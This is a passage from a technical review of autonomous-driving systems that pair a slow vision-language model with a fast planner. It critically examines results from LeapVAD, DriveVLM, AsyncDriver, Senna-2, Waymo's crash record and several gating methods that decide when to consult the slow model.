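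LeapAD's controller also followed a mapped path with a point every metre, while networks such as TransFuser receive only a few widely spaced points and have to work out the path between them from sensor data. A car on a mapped path is unlikely to leave the road or take a wrong turn, which probably explains some of LeapAD's perfect route completion. Ma and colleagues note that a neural network could generate the path instead. However, a network would sometimes make mistakes, and LeapAD's scores do not reflect them.

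Neither LeapAD nor LeapVAD has a published result on Bench2Drive. Agents near the top of that benchmark score between 86 and 89, but these scores are not comparable with LeapVAD's 88.2 on Town05 Short because the Town05 Short scenarios were much simpler.

### Driving in other towns

If the stored experience contains general driving knowledge, it should also help in towns where the agent did not collect it. Ma and colleagues tested this in both directions, using the small model after training it on the records and also giving it examples from them.

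| Test town | Source of records | Average route | Driving score | Route completion | Infraction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town05 | Other towns | 70 m | 75.7 | 92.1% | 82.7 |
| Town05 | Town05 | 70 m | 78.1 | 91.7% | 85.9 |
| Town01 | Town05 | 129 m | 68.7 | 100% | 68.7 |
| Town04 | Town05 | 119 m | 95.1 | 98.0% | 96.6 |

The two Town05 rows are the most informative because they use the same routes. Records from other towns worked almost as well as local ones, scoring 2.3 points lower. This is fairly good evidence that ordinary records transfer between towns, at least within one simulator where every town has the same kinds of vehicles, signs and lights.

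The other two rows are harder to interpret. The memory bank was the same in Town01 and Town04, so the 26-point difference between them must come from the towns. Route length explains little of this difference, since the averages are similar. It does explain some of the difference between Town01 and Town05, because at the Town05 rate of penalties, the infraction score over 129 metres would be about 76, compared with the 68.7 that LeapAD got in Town01. Measuring transfer in Town01 or Town04 would also require a score there with local records or with no records. The VLM had already trained on images from both towns, so only the records were being used in new towns.

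### DriveArena

Ma and colleagues also tested LeapVAD, with its bank of 18,100 CARLA records, in the more realistic DriveArena simulator on two routes in Boston and two in Singapore. DriveArena computes a PDM score for the planned path at every step, then multiplies the average by route completion to get its own driving score.

The average PDM score was 85.6 without the memory bank and 89.2 with it. Ma and colleagues conclude that experience from CARLA can transfer to real-world driving. The gain is encouraging because the retrieved scenes matched poorly and could have made the driving worse. But results varied widely between the four routes, and a 14-point gain on one route alone would produce the whole difference. DriveArena is also still a simulator, though its images look more like real streets than CARLA's do.

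The agent's scene encoder had already been trained on this kind of image. Its training data included nuScenes, a dataset of real driving in Boston and Singapore, and extra images that Ma and colleagues generated with DriveArena itself. The agent carried over mainly the text of its records from one simulator to the other. The PDM score is a poor measure of one of the main lessons in those records because it does not penalise running a red light.

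LeapVAD achieved the best results of the agents compared in DriveArena. The other agents output a path directly, while LeapVAD's language model outputs a meta-action that a conventional planner turns into a path. The planner generates smooth candidate curves between the car's present and target states, then selects one based on smoothness, speed and distance from obstacles. Most of these properties also raise the PDM score, so the planner may account for part of LeapVAD's lead.

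### What changed between LeapAD and LeapVAD

The same planner complicates the comparison between LeapAD and LeapVAD in CARLA. LeapAD's controller followed the mapped path at the speed set by the language model. LeapVAD's planner looks five seconds ahead, accounts for obstacles and can change lanes. If the simulator gave it the obstacles' positions, it could avoid vehicles that the VLM had missed, and a reduction in collisions would then be weak evidence about the language models.

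Ma and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the VLM's new ability to process image sequences. This is plausible, because sequences show speeds and motion trends, which are useful for driving. But no run isolates their effect from the other changes made at the same time. GPT-4o replaced GPT-4, the VLM had more training data, and the agent gained lane changes and navigation instructions.

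When the analytic process drove alone, without a memory bank, its score rose 5.3 points, from 81.3 with GPT-4 in LeapAD to 86.6 with GPT-4o in LeapVAD. The best score of the small model it teaches rose by a similar 5.1 points, from 83.1 to 88.2. Better perception, a better planner and a stronger teacher could therefore account for all of the progress between versions, and the way the two processes share the work may not have improved.

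Ma and colleagues acknowledge that LeapVAD requires too much computation for direct use in a real vehicle. They suggest either compressing the small model or using all of LeapVAD, including the process they call fast, as a slow planner above a fast driving network.

### Two published failures

The two published LeapAD failures show which part of the agent caused the infraction, which its scores do not. One was a red-light violation that began on yellow, and the other was a collision with a car that the VLM had not reported.

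The heuristic process could have prevented the red-light violation. Ma and colleagues explain that the agent had no information about how long the light would stay yellow, but a driver doesn't need this to follow the usual rule, which is to stop if there is room to do so comfortably. The agent had its speed and an estimate of the distance. At 3 metres per second, a car braking gently at 2 metres per second squared stops within 2.3 metres. The small model should have chosen either to stop early or to keep going, but it chose "decelerate", which lowers the target speed by only one metre per second.

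The analytic process could have helped only by supplying, in advance, a record of a similar scene with the right decision. Reflection might not have produced such a record, because it starts after an accident, and a car that runs a red light on an otherwise perfect drive scores 70, well above the threshold of 50 in LeapAD's reflection experiment.

Neither process could have prevented the collision with the unseen car. Both work from the VLM's description, which left out the car at the edge of the cameras' view, and reflection does not correct the VLM. A wider camera view or a record of vehicles that had recently moved out of view could have prevented the accident. LeapVAD's image sequences could provide part of that record if the car was visible in an earlier image.

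Even with a perfect description, LeapAD could only have changed its speed in response. LeapVAD can also change lanes, but at night its VLM sometimes makes the opposite error and mistakes lights for vehicles, which may lead the agent to brake for a car that does not exist.

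## Slow and fast models running at the same time

Some driving systems, unlike LeapAD, keep a large model running throughout the drive while a faster model controls the car using the large model's latest output. That output can be a rough path, a vector of hidden features, a command, or the large model's cached internal state. Hu and colleagues distinguish explicit guidance, which a person can read, from implicit guidance, which consists of a network's internal numbers. Explicit guidance is easier to check before the car acts on it, but implicit guidance can contain more detail, and the large model doesn't have to spend time writing it out.

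### A rough path for a conventional planner

*DriveVLM* (Tian, Gu and colleagues, 2024) describes a 9.6-billion-parameter VLM that plans entirely in text. The model receives four images from the last three seconds, describes the weather and the road, and lists the objects that matter. It then writes a sequence of meta-actions, explains how to carry them out, and gives the coordinates of a path.

Vision-language models (VLMs) are slow and poor at judging exact positions, so Tian and colleagues built DriveVLM-Dual, which combines a VLM with parts of a conventional driving system. A 3D detector supplies the positions and past movements of the objects that the VLM has picked out. If the detector doesn't recognise an object, such as debris on the road, the VLM works from the images alone.

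The VLM's path then goes to a faster planner as a starting point. An optimisation-based planner begins its search from that path, and a neural planner takes it as an extra input. Because the planner runs more often than the VLM, it can adjust the path as the scene changes. However, the path doesn't include the reason for its shape. If the VLM steers wide of a truck because the truck's load sticks out, the planner receives only the points and may straighten the path.

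Tian and colleagues tested the combination on nuScenes with three different fast planners.

| Fast planner | Collision rate alone | Collision rate with DriveVLM |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.31% | 0.20% |
| Simple network | 0.20% | 0.13% |
| VAD | 0.14% | 0.10% |

DriveVLM on its own had a rate of 0.27%. It was worse than VAD but still improved VAD's paths, which suggests that the two make different mistakes.

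These are open-loop results, so a "collision" is a planned path that overlaps the recorded position of another object. VAD's improvement is four paths in 10,000. As with displacement error on nuScenes, a planner can score well on this measure without sensing the road, so the rates are weak evidence about safety. The simple network, a type that uses no camera images, had a lower collision rate than UniAD, which uses them.

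DriveVLM-Dual also ran in a real car with two processors, one for a fast driving network and one for the VLM. The VLM took 410 milliseconds on average, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 5.7 metres. To reach this speed, Tian and colleagues limited the VLM to fewer than four billion parameters, less than half the size of the model they tested on nuScenes. Its answers in their final speed tests were about 40 tokens long, which leaves little room for step-by-step reasoning. They conclude that the system works on real roads, but their evidence is a video demonstration, and they report no collision or intervention rate.

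### Hidden features for a neural planner

A language model can also guide a planner without generating text. *Asynchronous Large Language Model Enhanced Planner for Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2024) presents AsyncDriver, which does this with the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The model receives an encoded map, the recent movements of the car and 20 other road users, and route instructions, such as "turn right", with distances. AsyncDriver then passes the model's internal vector for the last input token to GameFormer, an existing planner that runs ten times a second.

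GameFormer uses attention, a calculation that selects the most relevant parts of its input. AsyncDriver adds a second attention term in each layer of the part that produces the path:

new features = attention to the scene + *g* × attention to the language model's vector

The weight *g* starts at zero, so the planner initially behaves as it did before. Training then determines how much influence the language model has.

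AsyncDriver's training has three stages:

1. GameFormer learns to plan from nuPlan's recordings of human driving.
2. Llama2 learns about driving from 2,500 questions and answers. GPT-4 wrote 1,000 of them, with reasoning, and rules generated the rest, which cover how paths, speeds and commands correspond. This stage changes only a small set of added weights.
3. The connected system learns to reproduce human paths from 180,000 recorded moments. To make the language model's features useful, training also requires the system to predict five things from them: the car's speed and acceleration, whether it should speed up or slow down, the state of the traffic light, whether there are neighbouring lanes, and whether a lane change is needed.

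Ang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *ASSCG* that the language model's weights stay fixed in the last stage. They later added a gate that determines when to consult the model.

Chen and colleagues tested AsyncDriver in closed loop on 279 difficult nuPlan scenes. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Planner | Overall score | No at-fault collision | Time to collision | Staying on the road |
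|---|---|---|---|---|
| GameFormer | 62.05 | 86.02 | 74.55 | 93.54 |
| AsyncDriver | 65.00 | 85.13 | 73.48 | 94.62 |
| PDM-Closed (rule-based) | 64.18 | 87.81 | 73.47 | 95.69 |

The language model raised GameFormer's overall score by almost three points, but the collision score fell slightly. The fall is equivalent to two or three of the 279 scenes, too few to show that AsyncDriver is more dangerous, but there is no sign that it avoids more collisions. AsyncDriver's collision score improved, to 87.63, only when Chen and colleagues added PDM's rule-based path scorer. That is about the same as PDM-Closed's score, even though the test set consists of the scenes in which PDM had done worst.

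Chen and colleagues also replaced the language model with an ordinary network with no language training. The larger version of this network scored 63.59, so about half of AsyncDriver's gain came from the additional network and training, and the other half from Llama2. Few studies of slow and fast driving models include this useful control.

Chen and colleagues also tested letting the planner reuse old features for longer. Even when Llama2 ran only once, at the start of a scene lasting about 15 seconds, AsyncDriver scored more than one point above GameFormer. They take this as evidence that the guidance is robust. But a car at 50 km/h travels about 200 metres in 15 seconds, and features from the start of the scene cannot include a pedestrian who appears halfway through. The benefit that lasts this long probably comes from information about the route and the layout of the road.

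The features influence how the car drives. When Chen and colleagues changed the route instruction to "stop" on an open road, the car slowed from 10.65 to 1.06 metres per second within six seconds. This influence would be useful if the language model detected a danger that the planner had missed, but a mistaken instruction could affect the car just as strongly.

### Commands for a planner

*Senna-2* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) passes both readable commands and the VLM's hidden features to a planner. The VLM, which has three billion parameters, receives one image from the front camera, the car's speed and a navigation instruction. It chooses one of four speed commands, the same four as LeapAD's, and one of five directions, including lane changes. An adapter network combines these commands with the hidden features and feeds them to the planner, which also receives its own images from several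 cameras.

A planner that receives a command does not necessarily follow it. In one test of Senna, the system's predecessor, the VLM correctly commanded the car to decelerate, but the planner reacted too late and the car hit the vehicle ahead. Song and colleagues designed Senna-2's training to make the two agree:

1. **Driving pre-training.** The VLM and the planner learn separately from about 10,000 hours of human driving. Software labels each moment for the VLM with the command that matches what the driver did next. The adapter and planner then train together while the VLM stays fixed.
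2. **Open-loop alignment.** Software converts each planned path into a command and compares it with the VLM's. Where they differ, both models train on what the human driver did.
3. **Closed-loop alignment.** The system drives in realistic reconstructions of 1,044 risky recorded scenes. If a planned path brings the car within three seconds of a collision, training shortens it so that the car covers less ground. If the car is driving much too slowly, training lengthens the path. The VLM then learns to give the command that matches the improved path.

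In the last step, the slow model learns from the fast one, which is the reverse of LeapAD's arrangement.

Song and colleagues measured the at-fault collision rate, the share of test scenes in which the car's own poor decision causes a collision. They used 256 reconstructed scenes not used in training. The last column below is calculated from the rates.

| Version | At-fault collision rate | Approximate number of scenes |
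|---|---|---|
| Planner without the VLM, stage 1 | 0.288 | 74 |
| Planner with the VLM, stage 1 | 0.144 | 37 |
| With the VLM, stages 1 and 2 | 0.118 | 30 |
| With the VLM, all stages | 0.077 | 20 |

Adding the VLM halved the at-fault collision rate, a difference of about four standard errors, which is much too large to be chance. This is some of the best evidence that a slow model can make a fast planner safer, because the test was closed-loop, measured collisions directly and compared versions with and without the VLM.

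Why the VLM helped is less clear. Unlike Chen and colleagues with AsyncDriver, Song and colleagues did not try replacing the VLM with an ordinary network of similar size. They also trained the planner further when they connected it to the VLM, and they do not report whether the version without the VLM received as much training. The VLM outputs a command without writing out any reasoning, so the result provides little evidence about step-by-step reasoning. The command alone was nearly as useful as the full guidance. The collision rate was 0.148 with commands but no hidden features, and 0.151 with hidden features but no commands.

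The paper also reports a 34.7% fall in at-fault collisions, from 0.118 to 0.077, which it attributes to the third training stage. Both versions compared include the VLM, so the fall measures the effect of closed-loop training, not of adding a slow model. The difference is about ten scenes, or 1.6 standard errors if the two sets of results are independent, so it could be partly due to chance.

Closed-loop training can also help a planner that has no VLM. RAD, a planner trained by reinforcement learning in similar reconstructions, had an at-fault collision rate of 0.113. Song and colleagues argue that Senna-2's lead over RAD shows the value of aligning the two models. But the systems differ in other ways, and a fairer test would put Senna-2's own planner through the third stage of training without the VLM. Senna-2's lead is also smaller when all collisions count, regardless of fault, with a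 rate of 0.269 compared with RAD's 0.281.

Song and colleagues acknowledge that the VLM cannot run ten times a second on a car's computer, so it runs less often and the planner reuses its stored features between runs. They do not report how the collision rate changes as those features get older.

### Cached internal state

*Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* deals directly with the age of the guidance. It starts from LMDrive, a language-guided agent whose seven-billion-parameter language model reprocesses the entire visual history for every decision. With 40 stored frames, this takes 89 milliseconds. CARLA advances in 50-millisecond ticks, so LMDrive decides on every second tick and repeats its last command on the ticks in between.

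The new version, FastSlow-LMDrive, avoids most of this repeated work. As a language model processes each token, every layer calculates numbers that it reuses when processing later tokens. FastSlow-LMDrive keeps these numbers in a cache. Every four ticks, or five times a second, the language model adds the latest frame to the cache, which takes 21 milliseconds. The model is frozen, meaning its weights don't change during training.

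The action expert, a smaller network with 337 million parameters, runs at every tick. It combines the cache with the current camera frame, the car's speed and its own previous plan, then predicts five points on the path ahead. Processing the current images and running the action expert take 32 milliseconds in total, however long the history is.

To prepare the expert for an outdated cache, the software hid a random number of the most recent frames from the cached history in each training example, so the expert had to compensate using the current frame. This reduced its average path prediction error from 3.7 to 3.1 centimetres, even in a test with an up-to-date cache.

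During the drive, the cache is at most three ticks (0.15 seconds) old. A car at 50 km/h travels about two metres in that time. This delay is much shorter than SWIFT's one to two seconds, and the language model does not write out any reasoning, so the study provides little evidence about guidance that takes seconds to produce.

*Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* reports results for three agents on 32 short routes in Town05, the town where the expert trained. One agent is a frame-skip control that uses the same expert but, like LMDrive, makes a new decision only on every second tick.

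| Agent | Decisions per simulated second | Driving score | Route completion | Infraction score | Vehicle collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMDrive | 10 | 28.8 | 37.0% | 0.80 | 3.2 |
| FastSlow-LMDrive, frame-skip | 10 | 34.0 | 82.1% | 0.45 | Not reported |
| FastSlow-LMDrive | 20 | 32.9 | 94.0% | 0.37 | 11.2 |

The full system completed two and a half times as much of each route as LMDrive, and its driving score rose by four points. But it hit other vehicles three and a half times as often per kilometre.

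Other errors became much rarer. Departures from the route fell from 25.0 to 4.3 per kilometre, and collisions with fixed objects fell from 10.3 to 2.2. The combined rate of collisions with vehicles and fixed objects barely changed, from 13.5 to 13.4 per kilometre. The new agent was much better at staying on the road, but it often hit other vehicles there. This did not make it safer, because a collision with another vehicle puts more people at risk than a collision with a fence.

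The frame-skip control separates the effect of the expert from the effect of deciding more often. With the same number of decisions per second as LMDrive, the expert raised route completion by 45 points. Doubling the decision rate added another 12 points and reduced red-light violations from 10.4 to 6.9 per kilometre, but the driving score was about a point lower, which is within the variation between runs.

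The most important figure for safety, the frame-skip agent's vehicle-collision rate, is missing, so the results don't directly show whether the expert or the higher decision rate caused the additional collisions. The infraction scores give a rough indication. Adjusted to a complete route with the formula used earlier for Town05 Long, they are about 0.55 for LMDrive, 0.38 for the frame-skip agent and 0.35 for the full system. Most of the extra penalties therefore seem to have appeared when the expert was added. However, the score combines all types of infraction, and the frame-skip agent had only one run.

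### What exposure to traffic can explain

Driving farther would by itself explain why FastSlow-LMDrive had two and a half times as many collisions in total, but it would not explain why the system also had more collisions per kilometre.

Differences in traffic could still explain part of the increase. LMDrive usually failed early, so it drove mostly near the start of the routes, and a car that has left its lane or got stuck meets less traffic. FastSlow-LMDrive got as far as busy junctions that LMDrive never reached.

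This effect would have to be large. Suppose FastSlow-LMDrive had LMDrive's rate of 3.2 collisions per kilometre on the first 37% of each route. To average 11.2, it would need about 16.4 collisions per kilometre on the rest, making the later parts of the routes about five times as dangerous as the first. That is possible if the routes begin on quiet roads, but the results don't show that they do. Collision rates for the stretches that both agents completed would settle the question.

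The study concludes that exposure explains only part of the increase and that the expert has not learned to handle traffic safely. It suggests that the training data are responsible, because short clips from one town include few encounters with dense traffic at signals. The conventional controller may also have contributed, since its settings were designed for ten decisions per second.

Results from other towns fit this explanation. In two towns where the expert had not trained, it completed 84% and 94% of the routes, compared with 41% and 31% for LMDrive. On eight routes of several kilometres in a third town, it completed 85%, but its infraction score fell to 0.04, which would mean about six collisions with vehicles per route if those were the only infractions. LMDrive completed 13% of these routes but got a higher driving score (5.98 compared with 2.96), mainly by standing still.

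All of these agents include the language model, so the study measures the benefit of improving the fast process, not the benefit of having a slow one. An expert given only the current images and the route instruction might have driven as well or failed to follow the route.

### Li Auto's two models

Li Auto, a Chinese carmaker whose engineers helped to write *DriveVLM*, sells cars with a similar pair of models. The company presented the design in July 2024, according to KrASIA's *Li Auto advances in self-driving tech*. A fast network converts sensor data directly into a path, and Li Auto considers this network sufficient for about 95% of driving. A VLM with 2.2 billion parameters helps with the other 5% by passing its decisions to the fast network. If there is a pothole ahead, for example, the VLM suggests slowing from 40 to 32 km/h. Li Auto's engineers cut the time the VLM needs from 4.1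 seconds to 0.3.

Both models run all the time, though the percentages might suggest that they take turns. Lang Xianpeng, Li Auto's head of driving research, said in KrASIA's interview *Why Li Auto is revving up its smart driving efforts, chasing Tesla* that the VLM runs three or four times a second and the fast network more than ten times. Li Auto also kept some hand-written rules to block extreme commands, such as suddenly turning the steering wheel by 180 degrees.

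At 40 km/h the car travels 3.3 metres in 0.3 seconds. That distance is acceptable for a pothole the cameras can see well in advance, but if a child ran into the road, the car would have to rely on the fast network.

Li Auto released the system to owners of its better-equipped cars in October 2024, according to Gasgoo's *Li Auto rolls out ‘end-to-end + VLM’ smart driving system via OTA* (2024). Five months later, the company announced a successor, MindVLA, which Gasgoo's *Li Auto unveils next-gen autonomous driving architecture MindVLA* (2025) describes as a model that integrates the two parts. By September 2026, Li Auto was sending a later version, VLA 2.0, to nearly a million users, as Internet Info Agency's *Li Auto Launches Maha VLA 2.0 and OTA 8.6 on September 10* (2026) reports.

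42how's *LI Auto i8 Launches* (2025) attributes this rapid change to how the earlier two-model system was trained. It says the system learned by imitating human drivers, so its ability depended on the amount, variety and quality of the recorded driving. A single model trained the same way would have the same limitation, so the change does not show that the two-model system was unsafe.

None of these accounts compares crashes with and without the VLM. Human drivers also supervise the cars and take over when necessary, so even a low crash rate would be partly due to their attention.

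### Waymo's driver and its crash record

Waymo operates cars with no human driver. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses the same fast and slow terms for two networks that work side by side. The fast one, the sensor fusion encoder, combines camera, lidar and radar data to locate objects. The slow one, a VLM trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes from camera images. Both feed a third network, which predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path.

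Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle. The lane beside it may be clear, so a system that only looks for free space could drive past, but the VLM can signal that the car should take another route or turn around. The fast network handles dangers that leave no time for the VLM to respond. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, gives the example of something appearing from behind a parked car, where "milliseconds really matter".

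Like LeapAD's designers, Waymo uses distillation, in this case to turn models too large for a car into smaller ones that run on board. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports that VLMs reason well about a scene but are too slow for real-time control and lack spatial awareness. This experienced developer's judgement favours splitting the work between slow and fast models, but the post gives no measurements to support it.

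Waymo's crash record is very good. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million kilometres) with no human driver. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with an estimate for human drivers in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
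| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The human figures come from police reports, adjusted for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. For injury crashes, Waymo also adds an allowance for the 32% that, by a national estimate, nobody reports to the police. That estimate may not fit every city, but even without the allowance, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, almost four times Waymo's.

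The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, independently analysed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and also found fewer crashes. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The results varied by city, with 76% fewer in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where there was little data.

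These figures are good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers. They can't show how much of the difference comes from splitting the work between a fast and a slow model, because the cars differ from human drivers in many other ways. The cars have lidar, radar and detailed maps, and they never get drunk or tired. A separate validation layer also checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block a dangerous one.

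Timing is another problem. Google announced Gemini in December 2023, so a VLM trained with it cannot have prevented crashes in the part of the record before then. Neither of Waymo's posts gives the date the VLM began to influence its cars.

The types of crash Waymo avoids also suggest that the VLM is not the main reason for its low crash rate. Nearly half of the reduction in injury crashes comes from collisions with other vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 15 and human drivers would have had an estimated 404. Most of these are presumably ordinary conflicts, which a car avoids through accurate sensing and quick reactions. Burning vehicles and police hand signals are so rare that a VLM could handle them perfectly and hardly change the overall rate.

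To measure the VLM's contribution, Waymo would need an ablation, comparing the same cars with the VLM on and off. Even if removing the VLM raised injury crashes by half, each group of cars would need to drive roughly 120 million miles on public roads for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The test would also expose people to a risk that Waymo believes it can avoid. Waymo could run the comparison more safely and cheaply in its simulator, using scenes unusual enough for the VLM to matter, but neither post includes such a result.

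## Deciding when to reason

A slow model that runs throughout the drive uses computation even on an empty road, and some of its advice is wrong. Many designers therefore add a gate to decide when the agent consults the slow process. Consulting it makes the car safer if

*p* × *b* > *d* + *h*

where *p* is the probability that the fast process is about to cause a collision and *b* is the probability that the slow process would prevent it. On the other side, *d* is the extra collision risk from waiting for an answer, and *h* is the risk that bad advice spoils a good decision.

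The extra risk *d* matters most when a single model stops to reason, and it is close to zero if a fast planner keeps driving in the meantime.

Written reasoning makes driving worse often enough to matter. In *BLUE*, Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied SimLingo, a VLA that normally writes out its reasoning before it plans a path but can skip this step. They ran it both ways repeatedly on all 220 Bench2Drive routes. Writing out the reasoning improved the driving on 14.5% of routes, made it worse on 23.6% and had no clear effect on the rest. Overall, SimLingo succeeded on 69.6% of routes when it never wrote reasoning and on 66.9% when it did so at nearly every step.

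An ideal gate that picked the better version for each route would have succeeded on 78.4% of routes. Ling and colleagues call this estimate conservative because a gate can also switch in the middle of a route. But picking the better of two results afterward counts lucky successes, so the highest success rate possible with one choice per route is probably lower.

### Timetables and uncertainty

The simplest way to decide when to reason is to run the language model on a fixed schedule. Ang and colleagues tested several schedules on the 279 difficult nuPlan scenes using AsyncDriver, in which a language model passes hidden features to a fast planner. Running the language model at every fifth frame instead of every frame cut the average computing time from 0.80 to 0.32 seconds per frame but lowered the score from 65.00 to 64.27.

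The best timetable varied between the 14 types of scenario. Consulting at every frame worked best for starting a right turn, and at every fiftieth frame for starting straight across a junction with traffic lights. Never consulting did best in scenes with high sideways acceleration, but by only 0.13 points (63.02, compared with 62.89 for every frame). Each type has about 20 scenes, and Ang and colleagues chose the best of eight timetables, so chance probably explains some of the variation.

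On scenes with high sideways acceleration, GameFormer, the fast planner that AsyncDriver builds on, scored only 49.03. The "never" setting apparently kept the version of the planner trained jointly with the language model. If so, nearly all of the improvement on these scenes came from joint training, and live advice added nothing.

*FASIONAD++* (Qian, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses the fast planner's uncertainty to decide when to reason, rather than a fixed schedule that takes no account of what is happening on the road. The planner proposes several paths and predicts a reward for each, based on safety, comfort and efficiency. Each prediction is a probability distribution, and a wide distribution means high uncertainty. The planner drives alone when the predicted reward is high and the uncertainty is low. Otherwise, a vision-language model (VLM) answers set questions about the scene and suggests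 a high-level action, and the planner revises its path.

On nuScenes, this trigger reduced the share of cases in which the VLM ran to 8.7%, from 23.1% when it ran asynchronously. The collision rate stayed at 0.18%, compared with 0.25% for the fast planner alone. The trigger therefore saved computation without increasing collisions, though the test was open-loop.

The closed-loop evidence is weaker. On Town05 Short, the system had a driving score of 64.8, compared with 64.3 for VAD, a driving network with no language model. It completed slightly more of the routes (89.0% against 87.3%), but dividing driving score by route completion gives infraction scores of about 0.73 for the system and 0.74 for VAD, which show no sign of safer driving. Qian and colleagues also left out the most useful comparison, their own fast planner without the VLM.

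Uncertainty is a poor trigger for the VLM when the planner is confidently wrong. If the planner fails to detect a cyclist, it evaluates a path through the cyclist as if the road were empty. It predicts a high reward with low uncertainty, so the VLM doesn't run.

### Checking the fast path before using it

A gate can also examine what the fast model is about to do. Ang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Representational Complementarity to Dual Systems*, describe DualDriveVLA, which works in four steps:

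1. A vision-only network plans a path.
2. A separate scorer looks at the image and the path, and predicts the parts of the PDM score.
3. If the predicted score reaches a threshold, the system uses the path.
4. If it does not, a VLM-based planner proposes another path. Software adds nine blends of the two, and the scorer picks the best of the eleven candidates.

The VLM contributes internal features and writes no reasoning. HybridDriveVLA, a version without the threshold, runs both planners every time.

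| System | When the VLM runs | PDM score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-only planner | Never | 88.9 | Not given |
| VLM-based planner | Always | 90.8 | About 280 ms |
| DualDriveVLA | About 15% of scenes | 91.0 | About 150 ms |
| HybridDriveVLA | Always | 92.1 | Not given |

DualDriveVLA's improvement over the vision-only planner was about two thirds of HybridDriveVLA's, and it used the VLM in about one scene in seven. Its lead of 0.2 points over the VLM-based planner is too small to matter, so its main advantage is speed.

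The average time understates the delay in hard scenes, where the VLM starts only after the vision-only network and the scorer have finished. If the VLM-based planner adds 280 milliseconds, an overall average of 150 milliseconds implies about 110 for an easy scene and 390 for a hard one. In the scenes that the gate classifies as hardest, the car would wait about 110 milliseconds longer than if it had used the VLM from the start. At 50 km/h, it would travel about 1.5 metres in that time.

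For collisions, the main results cover only HybridDriveVLA, which scored 98.6 out of 100 on "no at-fault collision", compared with 97.9 for the VLM-based planner. Choosing between two planners' paths therefore seems to avoid some collisions, but it is unclear how much of this benefit remains when the VLM runs in only 15% of scenes.

The same work shows why a gate should not always choose the slow model's path in difficult scenes. Ang and colleagues found 187 complex scenes, such as junctions and roadworks, in which one planner's path was far better than the other's. The VLM-based planner's path was better in 139 of them, and the vision-only planner's in 48. A rule that always followed the VLM would have chosen the worse path in about a quarter of these cases. DualDriveVLA's scorer, by contrast, can reject the VLM's path.

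### Learning when a call is worthwhile

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AdaDrive*, train a gate by comparing the planner's errors with and without a language model. For each recorded moment, the planner predicts a path both ways, and training measures how far each path is from the recorded one. If *E* is the error without the language model and *E′* the error with it, the gate learns to minimise

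loss = π × (*E′* + γ) + (1 − π) × *E*

where π is 1 if the gate calls the language model and 0 if it does not. The penalty γ discourages calls that bring little improvement:

γ = max(*m* − (*E* − *E′*), 0)

The margin *m* is 0.3. Suppose the error without the language model is 1.0. If the language model lowers it to 0.9, adding the penalty of 0.2 gives 1.1, so the gate should not call the model. If the language model lowers the error to 0.8, adding the penalty of 0.1 gives 0.9, so the gate should call it. Zhang and colleagues describe *m* as the improvement that justifies a call, but under this formula a call is worthwhile once the improvement exceeds half of *m*, or 0.15.

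A more serious weakness for safety is that the errors measure distance from a recorded path. A half-metre error is harmless on an empty road and could be fatal beside a cyclist, but the loss is the same in both cases.

AdaDrive's tests use CARLA routes with spoken-style instructions. On short routes, the agent ran its language model in 28% of steps and drove about as well as when it ran the model in every step. The learned timing helped, since the agent's driving score was 5.6% higher than with a fixed schedule that ran the model in 25% of steps.

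On the shortest routes, the planner without the language model had an infraction score of 0.84. Adding the gated language model raised it to 0.89, and weighting the advice by the gate's confidence raised it to 0.90. Route completion also rose from 82.6% to 87.6%, so the agent broke fewer rules or had fewer collisions while driving farther.

On the short routes, AdaDrive and a rival, AD-H, both have an infraction score of about 0.78 after adjustment to a full route with the formula used earlier for Town05 Long. AdaDrive's unadjusted score is worse, at 0.81 against 0.86, but it completed 85% of the distance and AD-H only 62%. On the longest routes, AdaDrive's score is still slightly worse after the adjustment, at 0.69 against 0.73.

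### ASSCG: query, reuse or ignore

Most gates only decide whether to ask for new advice. ASSCG, the gate that Ang and colleagues built for AsyncDriver, can also tell the planner to ignore advice it already has. Ten times per simulated second, it chooses one of three actions:

- **Query** runs the language model and stores its new advice.
- **Cache** reuses the stored advice.
- **Drop** replaces the advice with zeros, so that the fast planner drives without it.

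The argument for these actions is that the value of advice changes over time. A query is often followed by an "equivalent interval", in which another query would return almost the same advice. The "effective interval" is the time during which the planner uses one piece of advice. If the effective interval is much longer than the equivalent interval, the planner relies on outdated advice, and if it is much shorter, the agent wastes computation. In a "failure interval", the agent drives worse with advice than without it.

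In one example, AsyncDriver consulted its language model at all 150 frames of a drive along a straight road and crashed. With ASSCG, it consulted the model only at frames 0, 22 and 89 and avoided the crash. New queries would have changed little during the first 25 frames, and the model's advice was harmful between frames 25 and 40.

ASSCG bases its choice on a summary of the road and traffic, the summary's similarity to the stored advice, and the time since the last query. A small recurrent network combines these inputs with information from earlier frames. The gate adds about 0.02 seconds per frame.

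Ang and colleagues trained only the gate and left the rest of AsyncDriver unchanged. Training had two stages:

1. **Supervised training.** They ran 840 training scenes with eight timetables, from a query at every frame to none at all. For each scene, the gate learned to copy the actions of the timetable with the highest score.
2. **Reinforcement training.** The gate then drove each scene ten times with some random choices. It received rewards for safety, obeying speed limits, comfort and progress, and lost 0.001 for each query.

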